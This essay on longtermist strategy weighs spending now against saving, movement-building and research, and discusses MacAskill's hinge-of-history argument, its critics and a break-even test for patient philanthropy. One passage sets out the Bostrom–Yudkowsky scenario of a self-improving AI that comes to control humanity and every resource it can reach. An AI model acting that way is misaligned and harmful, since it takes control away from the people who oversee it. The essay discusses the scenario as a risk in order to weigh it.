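# Saving, movement-building and research as longtermist strategies when the date of transformative change is uncertain

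## What is the choice between acting now and building up resources?

People who want to improve the very long-run future have to decide when to use their resources, as well as what to use them on. They can work on a problem now, or spend years, perhaps generations, becoming richer, more numerous or better informed before they act.

A donor with $1 million to give and a graduate deciding what to do next, both worried about advanced AI, could each act now or build up resources first. The donor could pay this year for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing a catastrophe. She could also leave the money in the stock market for twenty years, or use it to train people who might do the research in ten years. The graduate could take a junior post at a safety organisation now, or start a five-year doctorate that will make him much more useful afterwards. Investing the money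 and starting the doctorate are probably both mistakes if the decisive events in AI are three years away, but the case for each is much stronger if those events are forty years away.

Both of them hold some form of longtermism, which *What are the different types of longtermisms* defines roughly as the view that a good influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) describe a stronger version, on which impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. The question of timing arises on either version, because it applies to anyone who cares about the far future and has limited means.

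Direct work is the use of money or labour on the problem itself; Greaves and Tarsney give AI safety research and campaigning for nuclear arms reduction as examples. Investment, in the broad sense that the debate needs, is the use of resources now in order to have more or better resources later. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, counts under it both financial saving and time spent increasing the number of people who share one's impartial aims. A doctorate fits the same description. Where only money is at stake the usual name is patient philanthropy, and the EA Forum's *Patient altruism* keeps the wider term in its title for the view that covers other resources too. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.)

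Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more, whether or not it matches people at every task. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI or transformative AI arrives. The spread of that distribution matters as much to a saver as the median, which is often the only figure people quote. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance of taking more than thirty has some reason to act now and some reason to save.

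### Money, people and knowledge

Invested money grows at the market return. The US stock market has averaged more than 7% a year over the past century, the economist Philip Trammell told Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*. At that rate, a sum doubles about once a decade and grows about a thousandfold in a hundred years. But savings can also be lost, and *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay from 2020, put the yearly chance that a government seizes the assets at 0.05% to 0.1% and the yearly failure rate of long-lived institutions at around 0.5%. The second figure is uncertain because it rests on Trammell's own cursory look at old foundations and on how long nations last. If it is right, an institution has a little better than one chance in three of surviving two centuries. Money would also be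 useless after human extinction, or in a world so rich that nobody needs it.

A movement grows by recruiting and training people. New members can recruit others, so numbers can compound as money does, and for a while they may compound much faster. But a movement also loses members much faster than a fund loses money. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* cites survey data suggesting that about 60% of people in effective altruism remained after four or five years, and a poll of one person's contacts that found 45% remained after five. From these figures, it estimates that value drift, a person or institution's shift away from its original aims, is roughly 10% a year, though the 45% figure implies a rate nearer 15%. At 10% a year, half of any intake would leave in under seven years, and a movement that stopped recruiting would lose more than nine in ten of its members within 25 years.

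Knowledge is different again, because using it does not use it up and other people's research provides much of it for free. MacAskill points out that scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, so a donor worried about extinction in 1970 could not have known about it. He uses a simple example to measure the value of such learning. A donor has a 60% chance of making the right decision about a unit of resources, with a payoff of 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. A later, better-informed person would have an 80% chance. The donor should pass the resources on, and should be willing to give up to 0.2 units to do so.

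Knowledge can become obsolete. The success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, gave researchers a more detailed idea of what technical safety work should look like, but it presumably also made work designed for other kinds of AI system less useful. MacAskill also expects improvements in our understanding to level off eventually, and accepts that past some point the disadvantages of delay outweigh the benefits.

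People can earn money and donate it, and money can pay for recruitment and training, though both conversions take time. In 2020, Trammell saw plenty of money in effective altruism and too few people to use it. But he argued in his conversation with Wiblin and colleagues that high demand for a person's skills this year is temporary and does not settle whether that person should work now or prepare for later.

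### The presumptive case for waiting

MacAskill begins his case for waiting with the length of the future. Civilisation might last as long as the Earth stays habitable, which is roughly a billion years, and perhaps longer. Someone who wants to influence all of that time but waits 200 years to start would miss only about one five-millionth of it. Over those 200 years, resources invested at a real (after-inflation) return of 5% a year would grow about 17,000-fold, turning a gift of $1,000 into one of about $17 million.

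That number somewhat overstates the benefit of investing, because the world economy will have grown as well. MacAskill therefore gives a second figure. If the return on investment exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy will be about seven times as large after 200 years. This is the better measure for many purposes, because salaries rise as people get richer, and a fund meant to influence a government or an industry has to be large relative to others with the same aim.

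The sevenfold figure is sensitive to the gap between return and growth. A gap of two percentage points gives a share more than fifty times as large by the same arithmetic, and with no gap the share does not grow. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, an EA Forum post of December 2025, argues that if returns did not persistently exceed growth, long-term investing would have no advantage over spending the money as soon as possible, unless one expected the world to go badly enough that giving became more cost-effective. That seems too strong, since a later donor might know more, but the purely financial part of the argument for waiting does depend on the gap. MacAskill takes the gap from the economist Thomas Piketty's work on capital.

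Trammell argues that a patient investor can gain on everyone else because most people care more about the near future than the distant one, and the prices of long-lived assets reflect this. He used land as an example in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of outright ownership, so somebody who buys a plot and sells the lease pays about 10% of the full price for control of the land from year 100 onwards. If the pattern held for a second century, control from year 200 would cost about 1%. The example shows how patient people can cheaply buy control of the distant future from people who care mostly about the present, but Trammell did not recommend land as an investment.

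All of this assumes that other things are equal, most importantly the quality of the opportunities available. A chance to prevent a catastrophe this decade may be worth far more than having seven times as much money in 2220.

### Influentialness

MacAskill wanted a measure of those opportunities that would bear directly on whether to spend or invest. He calls it influentialness: how much expected good one can do with the direct expenditure of a unit of resources at a given time, as opposed to investing it. The concept comes out of the model in Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, where the good that a funder does at a time depends on the amount spent, on how quickly returns diminish, and on a scale factor for the time itself. With x for the amount spent at time t, γ for the strength of diminishing returns and s for the scale factor, the good done is

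s(t) · x^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

or s(t) · log x in the special case where γ equals 1. In that special case a dollar added to a budget of $10 million does a tenth as much good as a dollar added to a budget of $1 million. Influentialness is the scale factor s. It is high when the same money, equally well spent, buys more expected value than it would at other times.

The gain from compounding can be weighed against the difference in influentialness between two dates. Suppose a donor is too small to run into diminishing returns, and her resources are measured as a share of the world economy. If waiting 200 years multiplies that share by seven, spending now is better only if the present is more than seven times as influential as the later date. The risk of losing the fund before then lowers that threshold. The comparison already accounts for any growth in knowledge, because influentialness depends on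 what people at the time know.

MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it. He calls such a moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody could have used resources to produce expected value. A person can also be highly influential without changing anything, like someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have discouraged him from entering politics but chose not to. Influentialness also varies between people alive at the same time, because a poor farmer in the Central African Republic lacks opportunities that a foundation in London has. MacAskill therefore proposes that, strictly speaking, influentialness should describe a particular person at a particular time.

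MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that people alive today are among the very most influential who will ever live, but others disagree, especially those who expect AGI soon.

### Patient and urgent longtermism

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described the two sides of this dispute in their now-familiar form in *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, which the organisation published in August 2020. He described patient longtermists as people who expect the crucial moment for action to come later and see preparation as the main task today. They think the threats we face now are no more pressing than later ones, though they may still consider present dangers serious. Urgent longtermists believe that critical events will occur within the next few decades, and the best-known reason for this belief was AI. Todd wrote that the patient view arguably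 goes back to Benjamin Franklin.

From the patient view he drew four priorities:

- global priorities research, which tries to identify future issues and better ways of dealing with them;
- a movement that lasts and grows steadily, either effective altruism itself or something like a campaign for the political representation of future generations;
- saving money for later longtermists to use;
- career capital, his term for the skills, connections, reputation and credentials that put a person in a better position to do any of the above.

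Todd said that everyone who took patient longtermism seriously still favoured spending some resources immediately on whatever looked most pressing, usually AI safety and other work to reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). Visible work on real problems also attracts people to a movement. Todd was not sure that patient longtermists would want much less direct work than many urgent longtermists did, and he thought most people gave some credence to both views.

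The urgent and patient views differ more when the critical period is near. In the podcast *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd gave rough numbers based on Trammell's model. A funder who thinks the next hundred years are unusually influential would spend a couple of per cent of their money each year, and a patient funder perhaps one percentage point less. A funder who thinks the same of the next ten years would spend something like 10%. Similarly, there would be no point in starting a doctorate if the critical period were coming next year, but if it is a few decades away, the two views will mostly give the same career advice and differ only over marginal cases. The graduate's decision therefore depends more on how likely he thinks it is that the critical period will come in the next few years than on which view he holds.

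Patience does not directly imply saving money, either. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, an EA Forum reply to people who had drawn that conclusion, argues that most of what longtermists call spending is already investment, because it pays for research, career development, books and community-building in the hope of having more people and resources with similar aims later on. A donor who funds a training programme, for example, is both giving and investing. The reply tentatively recommended that patient and urgent longtermists both give rather than save at the current margin. Surprisingly, it made a slightly stronger case for saving by urgent longtermists, because they were already taking many of their best opportunities and might want a cash reserve. The choice then depends on how good the available grants are, which is a messy empirical question.

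When Wiblin and colleagues asked Trammell what a new donor with $1 million should do, he was happy for the donor either to save it or to fund careful movement-building that also passes on the case for patience. He estimated about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would wish he had recommended less saving. He also noted that it is easier to spend saved money than to recover spent money, but added that a missed chance to prevent an existential catastrophe cannot be recovered either.

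## Are we living at an unusually influential time?

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose writing on future generations did much to inspire longtermism, wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", and the idea is still known by that name. He went further in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, saying it seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. In that case, he argued, only we could found a civilisation that spread through the galaxy and lasted for billions of years, but we could also destroy ourselves first.

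As MacAskill notes, Parfit asserted in his books that we live at an unusually influential time, but didn't argue for it. The EA Forum's *Hinge of history* lists two other prominent proponents, Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky argued in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes that advanced AI could make this century the most important ever by dramatically speeding up science and technology.

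### Perils and lock-in

MacAskill identifies two broader views of history that could support Parfit's claim. One is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, when a species has learned enough science to destroy itself but is not yet wise enough to be trusted with the knowledge. On this view, our time of perils began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens will soon add to the danger. If humanity survives, the period would end within a few centuries, once people have either brought the risks under control or settled enough other planets that no single disaster can kill everyone.

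The time of perils supports early action only if the risk of extinction is temporary and people today can do an unusual amount to reduce it. High risk alone would not make the present influential. If the risk stays high forever, humanity has a short future and there is much less to protect. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the expected time to extinction is only six centuries. If the risk will be higher later, later people may have better opportunities. If nobody can do anything about the risk, it gives no reason to spend money now.

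The other picture is value lock-in, the idea that some coming technology will let the people or machines then in charge keep their values in force indefinitely. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They describe an AI system that improves its own intelligence, uses the gain to improve itself further, and within perhaps days or weeks is more capable than the rest of humanity combined. The system then controls what happens to us and to every resource it can reach, and it uses that control to pursue either aims that differ from ours or the values people have managed to give it. Even if humanity survived, it could lose any chance to change course, so a fund that matured afterwards might have nothing left to influence.

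To test Parfit's idea, MacAskill turns it into a claim about influentialness: we are among the very most influential people ever (for instance, among the top million), out of an astronomical number who will ever live. This is a stronger claim than Parfit's because it is about people alive today rather than the next few centuries. MacAskill chose the stronger version because it bears on whether donors should spend now or save. Donors have a reason to save whether they expect the critical period in 100 years or in 1,000. Only donors who think their own lifetimes are far more influential than the time after their deaths have a reason of this kind to spend now.

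### The base-rate argument

MacAskill sets the prior probability that we live at an unusually influential time using Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which a person should reason as though she were a random member of the population she belongs to. If the population has n members, her prior probability of being among the m who have most of some quality is m/n. For example, a person in Scotland should start with a probability of 100 in 5.4 million that she is among the hundred funniest people there. She can revise that figure if audiences laugh a lot at her jokes.

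The population relevant to judging influence includes everyone yet to be born. Even a population a tenth the size of today's would add up to ten thousand trillion people over the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable. If humanity settled 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, and each supported that many people, the total would reach a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill's more cautious total of a hundred trillion people gives a chance of one in 100 million.

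A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this factor gives the updated odds. The table gives the factor needed to raise each prior to 10%. Its first row assumes that people continue to be born at about today's rate of ten billion per century.

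| Future considered | People to come | Prior chance of being in the top million | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next 1,000 years | 100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| A cautious long future | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | about 10 million |
| A billion years on Earth | 10,000 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 billion |
| 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars | a trillion trillion | 1 in a million trillion | about 10^17 |

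By comparison, a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives a Bayes factor of about 3 under reasonable assumptions. Statisticians have described a factor of 100 as decisive. MacAskill thinks the case for perils or lock-in consists of informal arguments about future events, and that few outside critics have examined these arguments closely. He sees little reason to give them more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

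The comparison with a trial is less damaging to MacAskill's argument than it looks, because he accepts that people often overcome tiny priors. In his example, the chance of dealing any particular sequence from a shuffled pack of cards is about 1 in 10^68, yet anyone who sees the cards face up on the table rightly believes that they fell in that order. His real objection is that the hinge claim is "fishy". If the cards came out in perfect order, with each suit running from two to ace, an observer should doubt that anyone shuffled the pack, because an unshuffled pack would explain the result much better.

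People who reason badly about their place in history could easily conclude that they live at the hinge of history. Suppose the chance of reaching this conclusion by mistake is only one in a thousand, and the prior probability that it is true is one in 100 million. Someone who reaches it is then 100,000 times as likely to be mistaken as to be right. To overcome these odds, believers would need to be extraordinarily reliable in a field where, MacAskill says, people have no good record and some record of being badly wrong.

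MacAskill also names two biases that push in this direction. The first is that events around us are more vivid than future events involving technologies nobody has imagined yet. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to annex the rival states at once, because this was the "one moment in ten thousand ages". The second is confirmation bias. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously, including MacAskill by his own account, may overstate the case for a conclusion that would help their cause. Both biases seem to me real dangers, whatever the exact size of the prior.

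### Is the prior really so low?

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) thinks that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim differs from what Parfit meant. MacAskill's version can be true only if an astronomical number of people will live, so anyone who knew it was true would know that humanity was safe from extinction for a very long time. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, that our survival is in doubt and that we should act wisely because of it. Mogensen suggests repairing the claim by requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical. Someone who thinks extinction quite likely can accept that version.

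The repair changes the prior. Let N be the number of people still to come, counting those now alive, in millions. If N were known to equal n, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/n. Since nobody knows N, the overall chance is the average of 1/n over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability:

Pr(top million) = Σ (1/n) · Pr(N = n) = E(1/N).

The chance of being in the top million is E(1/N), where N is the total population in millions. This can be much higher than 1/E(N), the reciprocal of the expected population. Suppose that N is equally likely to be 1 or 1,000. Then E(1/N) is just over 50%, because in half of the cases there are only a million people and all of them are in the top million. The expected value of N is about 500, so 1/E(N) is about 0.2%.

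Mogensen applies this to extinction. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior. This is about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. Evidence with a Bayes factor of less than 10,000 would then be enough to give a posterior probability of 10%.

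Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being in the top million is still one in a million trillion. A longtermist hopes to be one of the people who help bring about that long future, and this is still almost impossible on MacAskill's prior.

I think that consequence is a reason to distrust the prior. Suppose that existential risk this century is about one in six, as Ord estimates in *The Precipice*, that a few thousand well-placed people could lower it by a percentage point or two, and that humanity would probably last a very long time if it survived the century. Each of these claims might be false, but none seems as unlikely as one in a million trillion. Together they come close to implying that those few thousand people are among the most influential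 who will ever live. Anyone who starts from MacAskill's prior must therefore reject at least one of the claims with enormous confidence, before learning anything about weapons, pathogens or AI. MacAskill accepts one implication of this kind, saying that anyone who finds the hinge claim hard to believe must also reject the Bostrom–Yudkowsky account of superintelligence.

### A prior that favours early times

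In discussion with MacAskill, Ord proposed starting instead from a Jeffreys prior, which statisticians use when they know almost nothing about the rate of an event. A simplified case shows how such a prior can favour early times. Suppose each century has the same unknown chance of a decisive event, and n centuries have passed without one. The prior then gives the next century a chance of 1/(2n + 2), or about 0.5% after 100 centuries, roughly the time since farming began. The formula does not depend on how many people may live in the distant future, so a long future no longer makes the present look negligible.

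MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on the reference class, as the simplified case shows. If the count starts with the first *Homo sapiens*, perhaps 3,000 centuries ago, the chance for the next century falls to about 1 in 6,000. He also objects that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people very probably lived in the past. In the simplified case, someone at the dawn of farming would have given the decisive event about a 94% chance of happening within 100 centuries. Without further modification, the proposal also assigns inconsistent probabilities to different hypotheses, and it treats "most influential" differently from "most beautiful" or "funniest" for no obvious reason. MacAskill agrees that early people are more likely to be influential, but he wants the reasons for this to count as evidence rather than as part of the prior.

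That approach seems fair to me, provided the evidence then gets its full weight. One largely undiscussed piece of evidence is that, if every year carries some risk of extinction or lock-in, earlier centuries are more likely to contain people and to come before any lock-in. MacAskill sets this aside because Trammell's model already includes it in the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a response on the EA Forum, calls this a weird reason for leaving it out of a paper that otherwise barely uses the model. The omission does no harm to a donor who accounts for the risk when deciding how much to spend, but it makes the present look less special than it is.

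MacAskill also considers the fact that people can affect the future but not the past. He rightly gives it little weight, because the first person who ever lives has only about twice as many lives ahead of her as the median person.

### What is unusual about the present

All of humanity still lives on one planet, but if our descendants settle the galaxy, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many. MacAskill accepts that this makes our time clearly unusual, and he gives three reasons why it might make us influential. First, one disaster could kill everyone. Second, people can communicate almost instantly with almost anyone else, whereas a message would take more than four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Third, civilisation is small, so a given amount of money or labour is a large share of the total. If people settled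 0.1% of the Milky Way's stars and each settlement were as rich as the Earth is now, a millionth of the world's resources today would be only one part in 100 trillion of civilisation's resources.

He thinks the smallness of civilisation, in particular, should greatly raise our credence in the hinge claim, but that living on only one planet is weaker evidence for it. Parfit's example of the danger in his Oxford talk was a collision with a large asteroid, which has about a one in 100 million chance of happening each year. Astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 km across and over 95% of those larger than 1 km. Many mammals, reptiles and fish survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and humans are far more numerous and resourceful than any of them. Ord attributes almost two-thirds of his one-in-six estimate of existential risk to misaligned AI, and living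 on a second planet would give little extra protection against a hostile superintelligence.

The period of easy communication may also last a long time. In MacAskill's view in 2020, growth in the richest economies had slowed, populations might shrink, and humanity could stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. Even across the asteroid belt, a message travelling at the speed of light would arrive within about an hour. So civilisation might stay small enough for its members to communicate easily for the next 10,000 years.

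MacAskill regards rapid economic growth as the best argument for the hinge claim, and credits the argument to the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy grows at around 3.5% a year. Even at 2%, after 10,000 years it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore eventually slow, which makes the present period of fast growth a brief exception in a long history. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical inventions, those inventions are most likely to arrive while people are inventing quickly.

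MacAskill says that a person who thinks it even 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least 10% credence to our being in the most influential 10,000 years. At ten billion births per century, about a trillion people would live in those 10,000 years. With no reason to single out any of them, a given person's chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million. Multiplying this by the 10% credence gives one in 10 million, which is small but still 100 billion times the prior of one in a million trillion. An observed growth rate and a modest guess about what it means therefore raise the probability by far more than the factor of ten million that MacAskill thought so hard to find.

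I think this greatly weakens the base-rate argument against the broad idea that we live somewhere near the hinge. It gives much less reason to think we are more influential than people who will live in 2300 or 2800, which is MacAskill's main reply. He adds that rapid change also deprives longtermists of an advantage. In a stable world, patient people can carry out projects that produce benefits only after centuries, and they will find many good ones because almost nobody else is interested. Such plans go wrong too often when technology changes every decade.

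### The next thousand years

A donor deciding whether to save needs to compare the present with the times her money could reach, which are unlikely to include the year one million. MacAskill therefore also considers a narrower claim, that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next thousand years.

MacAskill thinks the restricted claim is more plausible than the full claim but still unlikely. In a century or two, civilisation will probably still be small, confined to one planet and growing fast, so these features give no strong reason to think this century more influential than the next. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* criticises him for not giving numbers for his own prior and posterior on either claim. On the figures in the table, the restricted claim starts at about 1 in 100,000 and needs a Bayes factor of about 10,000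 to reach 10%. That factor is large, but it is a thousand times smaller than the one MacAskill emphasised.

He gives several reasons to discuss more than the restricted version. Past periods of great influence may help us recognise future ones; if the founding of the world religions was such a period, the birth of new ideologies may be too. Even a small chance that a fund would last more than a thousand years could also matter, because the fund might by then own a significant fraction of the world's wealth. He disagrees with those who say it is enough to live at an enormously influential time, whether or not it is the most influential, arguing that they should still send their resources to a better time if there is one.

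That last reply relies too much on rank, which doesn't show how large the differences in influence are. A later century could be only 5% more influential than ours, which would be a poor reason to accept centuries of risk to the fund. People today could also rank well outside the top million and still be more than seven times as influential as people in 2220, the threshold for spending in the earlier example of a 200-year fund. We can infer very little about whether they pass that threshold from a prior about who belongs to the top million.

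### Does influence grow with knowledge?

MacAskill's second argument, which does not rely on a prior, is that influentialness has risen through history, mainly because knowledge and opportunities have grown. He expects both to keep growing and concludes that later people will be more influential than we are.

MacAskill's clearest case is a well-educated European in 1600. He thinks it fairly clear that this man should have passed his money on to us instead of trying to do good with it himself. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium and that piles of straw turned into mice. He also thought slavery natural and approved of torturing heretics. He could not have known how long the future might be, and most of the existential risks of his day were unknown and beyond his power to reduce.

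The case is weaker for 1920 and 1970, as MacAskill acknowledges. Alan Turing and I. J. Good recognised possible dangers from AI in the early decades of computing, but people could do little about misaligned AI or synthetic biology at the time. Few people would have had good reason to prioritise human survival before population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of future people, became a serious field with *Reasons and Persons*. The same is true of helping people alive at the time. In the 1920s nobody had cheap life-saving medicines to give to the very poor. By the 1970s there were superb opportunities, such as the eradication of smallpox, but donors could not reliably tell in advance which projects would turn out so well.

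MacAskill points out that we still don't know how AI and synthetic biology will develop, whether civilisation would recover from a collapse, how to forecast more than a few years ahead, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. Progress on any of these questions could change what a longtermist ought to fund. If we are badly enough mistaken about morality, our best efforts might even do harm.

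Mogensen points out that most of this evidence compares the present with the past. MacAskill says little to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, or people in 1200 more than people in 800. He mainly supports the claim that we are unusually influential compared with everyone before us, and the self-sampling assumption makes that improbable too. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill can't easily treat a low prior as a nearly decisive objection to the hinge claim while ignoring the low prior here.

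Mogensen also finds the definition of influentialness unclear about whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that it uses our own probabilities, but a person in 1600 with our knowledge could have done a great deal of good. Mistaken moral views are also an odd reason to call someone less influential, since they affect the good he would choose to do rather than the good he could do. To fix the definition, Mogensen suggests asking how much good, judged by our beliefs, past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good by acting on their own. This change preserves much of the argument but doesn't answer Mogensen's most serious objection, which concerns the line between spending and investing.

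We can reasonably expect knowledge to keep growing, but opportunities to use it may not grow too. If AI locks in a set of values in 2060, a wiser and better-informed person in 2100 may have almost no influence. No such event happened between 1600 and today, so we cannot use the record of those centuries to judge whether one is coming. The inductive argument therefore has little force against a donor who believes in lock-in, though it works well against one who already expects the next few centuries to be open-ended.

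### How MacAskill's view changed

By 2025 MacAskill had largely come to believe that the present is an unusually influential time. He was then a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy, working on what he called AGI preparedness. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he told Rob Wiblin that he took quite seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He took even more seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

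He described his earlier scepticism as an "outside view". It started from the improbability of living at a crucial time and from a century of steady technological progress, which one would expect to continue. An "inside view" starts from the mechanism that produces the trend. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential spread of the coronavirus seriously could see that it was about to disrupt ordinary life. He had informally compared the two approaches since 2017 and thought that certain people who used the inside view had been consistently right about the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and the scaling of AI. Some had also bet money on their views and earned far more than the market return.

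The four successful inside-view predictions bear directly on the "fishy" part of the base-rate argument, which relied on our being bad at such reasoning, but they are rather thin evidence. MacAskill said that he wished he had kept score more formally, and a few successes remembered afterwards do not show how many inside-view predictions failed. He also admitted that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his new views. All four successes concerned trends over a few years, such as the price of solar panels, so they are only weak evidence of skill at judging the hinge claim, which compares the present with everything that comes after it.

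AI progress is more relevant to MacAskill's complaint that the case for lock-in had no supporting data or trends. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said our evidence was radically better than in 2017. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and researchers had documented very fast growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

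He also had a reason, missing in 2020, for singling out the present from the centuries that follow. Progress in AI depends partly on investment, which was growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, and that can happen only once. Spending that begins at 0.1% of the world economy and doubles its share every year would exceed the whole of it within ten years, so the growth has to slow well before then. MacAskill concluded that the next five to ten years would bring an unusually large amount of progress towards AGI. AGI may not arrive in those years, but if it doesn't, one of the main causes of rapid progress will have weakened.

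An intelligence explosion would also undermine MacAskill's earlier expectation that humanity might spend thousands of years on Earth at a modest rate of growth. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a paper he discussed with Wiblin, sets the benchmark at a century or more of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this, he asked listeners to imagine that everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come about three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Technology would speed up while human deliberation and institutions stayed at about their present pace. MacAskill thought that people could leave many of the resulting problems to a well-aligned superintelligence, but he wanted work on the rest to begin beforehand. He also recommended slowing the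 explosion down.

This evidence doesn't show which prior to use, or whether a set of values could stay in force for millions of years. It also doesn't remove the bias towards vivid events, which is probably stronger now, in the middle of an AI boom, than it was in 2020. How much a donor or researcher can change is also uncertain, though MacAskill gave one encouraging example. He had attended seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013 and found them too speculative to have much effect, but he now thought the work had been enormously influential.

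But much faster AI progress could make our time pivotal without making us influential. Unlike MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, people today know that they may have an opportunity to shape the future, but they know much less about what to do with it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society shared by humans and trillions of AI systems would look like.

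## If the most influential time is later, should one save?

If people alive today are not among the most influential who will ever live, as MacAskill believed in 2020, it does not follow that they should save. The most influential time might be in the past, or so far ahead that no fund would last until then. Conversely, a donor may do better to save even if every later time is less influential than the present, because a dollar invested now can become several by the time she spends it.

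Influentialness compares how much good the same amount of resources would do if spent directly at different dates. A donor can only move money to later dates, and saved money earns interest but could be lost, so a test of whether to save has to include both the interest and the risk.

### A break-even test

Take one unit of money, small enough that diminishing returns don't matter. If the donor spends it on direct work today, it does I(0) of expected good, where I(0) is the influentialness of the present. If she saves it for T years at a return of r a year, it grows to e^(rT). There is also a hazard rate h, the yearly chance that the money becomes useless, so the chance that it survives is e^(−hT). Each surviving unit then does I(T) of good. Waiting therefore wins if

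e^((r−h)T) × I(T)/I(0) > 1.

Suppose the return r is 5% a year and the hazard rate h is 1%. Over ten years the first term comes to about 1.5, so spending now is better only if the present is more than 1.5 times as influential as the date ten years off. The threshold is 3.3 for a date 30 years off and about 55 for a date a century off. These rates are only illustrative, and small changes in them change the thresholds a lot. If the hazard rate were 6% and the return 5%, waiting 30 years would be better only if that later date were more than about 1.35 times as influential as the present.

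A donor can easily count the same risk twice. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists extinction, expropriation, value drift and changing opportunities as reasons to discount the future. In this test, the first three belong in h, while changing opportunities belong in I(T). A donor who has already lowered her estimate of the influentialness of 2056 because humanity may be extinct by then should leave extinction out of h. How much double-counting matters depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, cites the 0.1% a year that the Stern Review on the economics of climate change allowed for human extinction, which would reduce the value of a 30-year fund by only 3%. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a decade may estimate a hazard rate higher than any return she could hope to earn.

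Influentialness must also be measured in the same units as the return. If r is the return after inflation, I(T) is the good done by an inflation-adjusted dollar, which may fall because the world gets richer. Suppose the price of influence rises with an economy growing at 3% a year. Even if opportunities in 30 years are as good as today's, each dollar would buy only about 40% as much of them, and the gain from saving would shrink from a factor of 3.3 to about 1.35. On MacAskill's more cautious figure, where returns exceed growth by one percentage point, a hazard rate of 1% would remove the gain.

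The donor can't know I(T), so she has to use its expected value. In MacAskill's example, her best option today is worth 1, and a future person has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of one worth 0.5. The average is 1.25, so she should pass the money on. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and she should spend the money herself. MacAskill leaves investment growth out of this example. With a net gain of 4% a year, saving is better even in the second case if the money is invested for at least 11 years.

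The ratio also differs between causes. MacAskill notes that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion to 1 billion between 1990 and 2011, which tends to make good opportunities scarcer, while the number of animals raised for food in the United States rose from 1.8 billion in 1960 to 9.2 billion in 2015. Where the best opportunities are getting worse, he sees an argument for giving now and perhaps for borrowing to give more. The test supports borrowing if the present is influential enough to outweigh the interest on the loan, although most people find borrowing to give fanatical.

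### Only reachable times count

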